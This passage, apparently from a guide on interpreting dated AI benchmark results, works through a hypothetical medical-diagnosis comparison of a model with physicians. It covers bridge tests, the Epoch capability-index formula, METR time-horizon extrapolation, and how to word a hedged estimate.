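which gives about 80% to 95%. If the team drew the 60 cases at random, the model's accuracy on all 500 is probably in that range, and even the bottom of it is above the physicians' 74%. The physicians' score has its own margin of error. If that is 4 points either way, the model's lead is probably somewhere between about 5 and 23 points.

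The writer can then say that this model, as tested in December 2026, would probably diagnose more of these cases correctly than the physicians did in 2024. The result doesn't extend to other models or to patients in a clinic, whose details haven't already been written up as a case.

### When the 60 cases were hard ones

Including difficult cases, as Iacono advises, makes a bridge test more likely to reveal a problem but makes its score harder to interpret. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of items over levels of difficulty. On this view, 60 hard cases are a different benchmark from the original 500, so the model's 90% is not comparable to the physicians' 74%.

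The team needs the physicians' score on the same 60 cases. Suppose it chose cases that were hard for the old model but mostly easy for physicians, who got 57 right. The current model, with 54 right, is then still slightly behind the physicians on these cases, although comparing its 90% with their overall average of 74% would put it far ahead. The physicians would have that average across all 500 cases if they got 313 of the other 440 right.

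Choosing cases that the old model got wrong causes another problem, because a language model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. If the old model has an even chance of solving each of 30 of the 60 cases and no chance of solving the rest, it would get about 15 right on a rerun, and its score would rise from 0% to about 25% without any improvement in the model.

The team can avoid much of this by sampling old successes as well as old failures, then weighting the results. The old model failed 32% of the 500 cases and solved 68%. Suppose the bridge test has 30 random cases from each group. If the current model solves 24 of the old failures and all 30 of the old successes, its estimated score on the full test is

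$$0.32\times\frac{24}{30}+0.68\times\frac{30}{30}\approx 94\%$$

If the model solves all 30 old failures but only 24 of the 30 old successes, the estimate is 86%. The raw score is 54 out of 60 in both examples. A bridge test made up only of old failures would miss the six new mistakes in the second example.

### When nobody reran the old model

If the team tests only the current model, it can't tell how much of the rise from 68% to 90% is due to the model. Suppose it reruns the old model on the same 60 cases with today's prompt and tools, and the old model gets 48 right (80%). The change of model then accounts for only 10 of the 22 percentage points.

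The remaining six-case difference between the two models' scores could be luck. Suppose the current model solved eight cases that the old one missed, and the old one solved two that the current one missed. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

The comparison with physicians may be valid even without this rerun. If the team drew the 60 cases at random and graded them exactly as in 2024, the current model in its current setup still did better than the physicians had, although the writer can't credit the newer model with the whole improvement. But if the grader has become more lenient, the comparison with physicians isn't valid either.

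### When physicians use AI

The 74% is still correct for physicians working without AI in 2024, but if many now consult a model, it no longer shows how accurate physicians are in their normal work. METR's baseline of software developers became outdated in the same way.

The model's own score isn't enough to estimate how accurate physicians are when they use it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and physicians who consult it correct half of its mistakes. If they wrongly overrule 2% of its correct answers, their accuracy is about 93%. If they wrongly overrule 20%, it is 77%. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, the team has to test physicians again with the tools they now use.

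### Predicting a score from overall capability

When nobody can run a newer model on the old test, its scores on other tests may allow a prediction. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers estimate the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$
\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}
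$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. If they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks. The researchers fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated capability at 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. The public index uses a different scale, on which Gringras and Salahshoor give GPT-5 a value of 150.

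A single old score isn't enough to place a new test on this scale, because the test has two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope. The writer needs old scores from at least two models whose capability Epoch has estimated. Suppose the 68% in the medical case belonged to GPT-4o, and the team had also tested GPT-4, which got 60%. The slope is the difference between the two scores in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, divided by the difference in capability:

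$$
\alpha=\frac{\ln\frac{0.68}{0.32}-\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40}}{1.77-1.60}\approx 2.05
$$

With this slope, GPT-5 should score about 93%. But if GPT-4 had scored four points lower, at 64%, the slope would be about 1.05 and the prediction for GPT-5 only 84%. A four-point difference is within the margin of error for 500 cases. Two models of such similar capability are therefore a poor basis for a prediction, and old scores from several models further apart in capability would be much better.

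The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Epoch acknowledges isn't strictly true. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The predictions are fairly good on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation between models.

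Another objection is that a one-unit gain on a capability index may be a small practical improvement at one point on the scale and a large one at another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, where each degree means the same amount of extra heat. The objection is a good reason not to call a model "twice as capable", but it matters less for predicting a benchmark score, because anyone can check the prediction by running the test.

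### Why the middle of the range moves most

The formula produces an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. If $p$ is the current score, a small gain in capability raises it at the rate

$$\alpha\,p(1-p)$$

The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%. The same small gain in log-odds therefore moves a score of 50% about 25 times as far as a score of 99%. The table below shows the effect of a one-unit gain in log-odds.

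| Old score | New score | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6.5% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which in log-odds is a gain of

$$\ln\frac{0.413}{0.587}-\ln\frac{0.025}{0.975}\approx 3.3$$

Multiplying the odds of success by about 27, as happened on the Remote Labor Index, would take a score of 90% to about 99.6%. The score on the index rose by almost 39 points, compared with less than 10 for the rise from 90%. But the second gain looks larger when error rates are compared, because the failure rate on the index fell by less than half, while the rise from 90% would cut errors by about 96%.

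Faulty test items change this result. If they limit the score to 95%, the same gain of 3.3 would take a score of 90% only to about 94.8%. Someone who didn't know about the faulty items might conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Guessing has a similar effect at the bottom of the range, where the curve for a four-option test has to start at about 25%.

Very low and very high scores are also poor starting points for a prediction. Allowing for chance, the 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index could have been about 1% to 5%, so the gain could have been between 2.6 and 4.2 units. A score of exactly 0% or 100% can't be converted because it has no finite log-odds. Epoch has a related problem with new benchmarks. It thinks it probably overestimates their difficulty because so few models have done well on them.

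### Extrapolating a trend

The weakest method uses only the time that has passed. It is most common with METR's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

In November 2026 METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The median model in Gabashvili's audit was 15.6 months old at publication. If a model of that age was at the frontier on its release, its time horizon understates the current one by a factor of

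$$2^{15.6/3.6}\approx 20$$

METR's original data had a doubling time of around seven months from 2019 to 2025, which gives a factor of only about 5. The choice of doubling time matters more as a result gets older. For someone reading the same paper a year after publication, the factor is about 200 with the short doubling time and 15 with the long one.

METR's own figures provide a rough test of the method. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours. Over those 20 months, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give 47 hours, and one of seven months would give about seven. The measured figure fell between the two, although the comparison is inexact because METR had added harder tasks.

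Forecasters also have trouble choosing the rate. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how she had predicted the best horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Then Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after its predecessor had reached about five, and she decided her forecast had been too low. In November METR measured 27 hours, close to her original 24.

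### Why a longer horizon doesn't give an error rate

The time horizon is the length of task on which a model succeeds half the time, whereas an error rate comes from a particular set of tasks, so a 20-fold increase in the horizon doesn't mean 20 times fewer errors. To convert one into the other, a writer has to know how long the tasks take people and how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

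Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the standard calculation. For a model with horizon $h$, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ can be written as

$$p(t)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log_2\frac{h}{t}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls with length. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and scores 50% on a test made up entirely of one-hour tasks. The table shows what a frontier model would score on that test 15.6 months later, with two invented values of $\beta$.

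| Doubling time | Growth in horizon | Score if $\beta=0.3$ | Score if $\beta=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About 20-fold | 79% | 93% |
| 7 months | About 5-fold | 66% | 79% |

The error rate falls from 50% to somewhere between 7% and 34%. Dividing 50% by 20 would give 2.5%, which is far too low in every case.

The formula works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found a strong relationship between human time and difficulty for AI on METR's software tasks, but they cite weak relationships found by METR for understanding videos and by another study across a broad range of paid work. Nobody has established such a relationship for the 500 medical cases. A model may get a rash wrong that a physician recognises in seconds, but immediately spot a drug interaction that takes the physician an hour to work out.

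### How far to trust the horizons

METR has warned readers about several of these problems. In a post it published in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR 2026). The post also explains that the hours in a five-hour horizon measure how long the task takes a person, though they are commonly misread as how long a model can work alone.

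Long tasks are the hardest to measure, and they matter most for current models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set it released that month, and had estimated the times for the rest. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR added that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. In March, METR (2026) reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models came close to solving the whole set. Correcting one mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

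Errors in the level of the horizon don't necessarily affect its growth rate. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring because the correction uses only the doubling time, though a change of up to 10% either way in the 3.6 months could still put the 20-fold factor anywhere from about 15 to 28. The doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

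The correction is least reliable for the old results that need it most. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This most affects GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and are still the subject of many published papers.

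The rate of progress can also change. Epoch estimated that the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year on its capability scale before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. A forecast that extrapolated the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, because reasoning models were about to appear. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports another speed-up at a single company, though METR's measurement has substantial uncertainty.

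In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to other fields. METR's November update included tasks that call for more judgement. On one of these, designing new AI evaluations, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. These ratings show progress but can't be converted into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

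The gap may be large in everyday work too. Naam used ECI scores to estimate that frontier models in September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate for real research work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting benchmark scores to ECI scores and then ECI scores to hours, and errors in either step would carry through to the result. The relationship between capability and time horizon in Epoch's paper is close but not exact, and it is based on models released before most of those Naam was writing about.

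### What to write when no rerun is possible

If the writer in the medical case can't run any model on the 500 cases, they can still make a rough estimate from the old scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. At the rate of 0.55 units a year given in Epoch's paper, the frontier would be about 0.7 units above GPT-5 by December 2026. A model at that level should score about 92% or 98%, depending on which of the two slopes calculated earlier the writer uses.

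The low end of the range should be the old score of 68%, not 92%. Both 92% and 98% assume that diagnosis has improved in line with other tasks, and some abilities haven't. Commercial models, for example, invented package names about as often in 2026 as in 2024. If the answer key has errors, the high end should be below 98%.

The range of 68% to 98% includes the physicians' 74%, so the estimate doesn't show whether the best model would now beat them. The writer can still judge which is more likely by working out the slope needed to reach 74%. For a model at the estimated frontier, getting there from 68% takes a slope of only about 0.18, compared with the estimates of 1.05 and 2.05. It is therefore reasonable to write "probably above 74%", but not to leave out "probably".

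A full statement gives the range, the assumptions behind it and the date:

In 2024, GPT-4o diagnosed 68% of 500 written cases correctly, and physicians working without AI averaged 74%. Nobody has tested a newer model on these cases. We estimate that the best model available in December 2026 would score between 68% and 98%, and probably above 74%. We get 68% by assuming no progress on this task since 2024, and 98% by assuming as much progress as on other benchmarks.

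A writer with room for only one sentence should give the measurement and leave out the estimate: "In 2024, GPT-4o diagnosed fewer of these cases correctly than physicians did, and nobody has tested a newer model on them."
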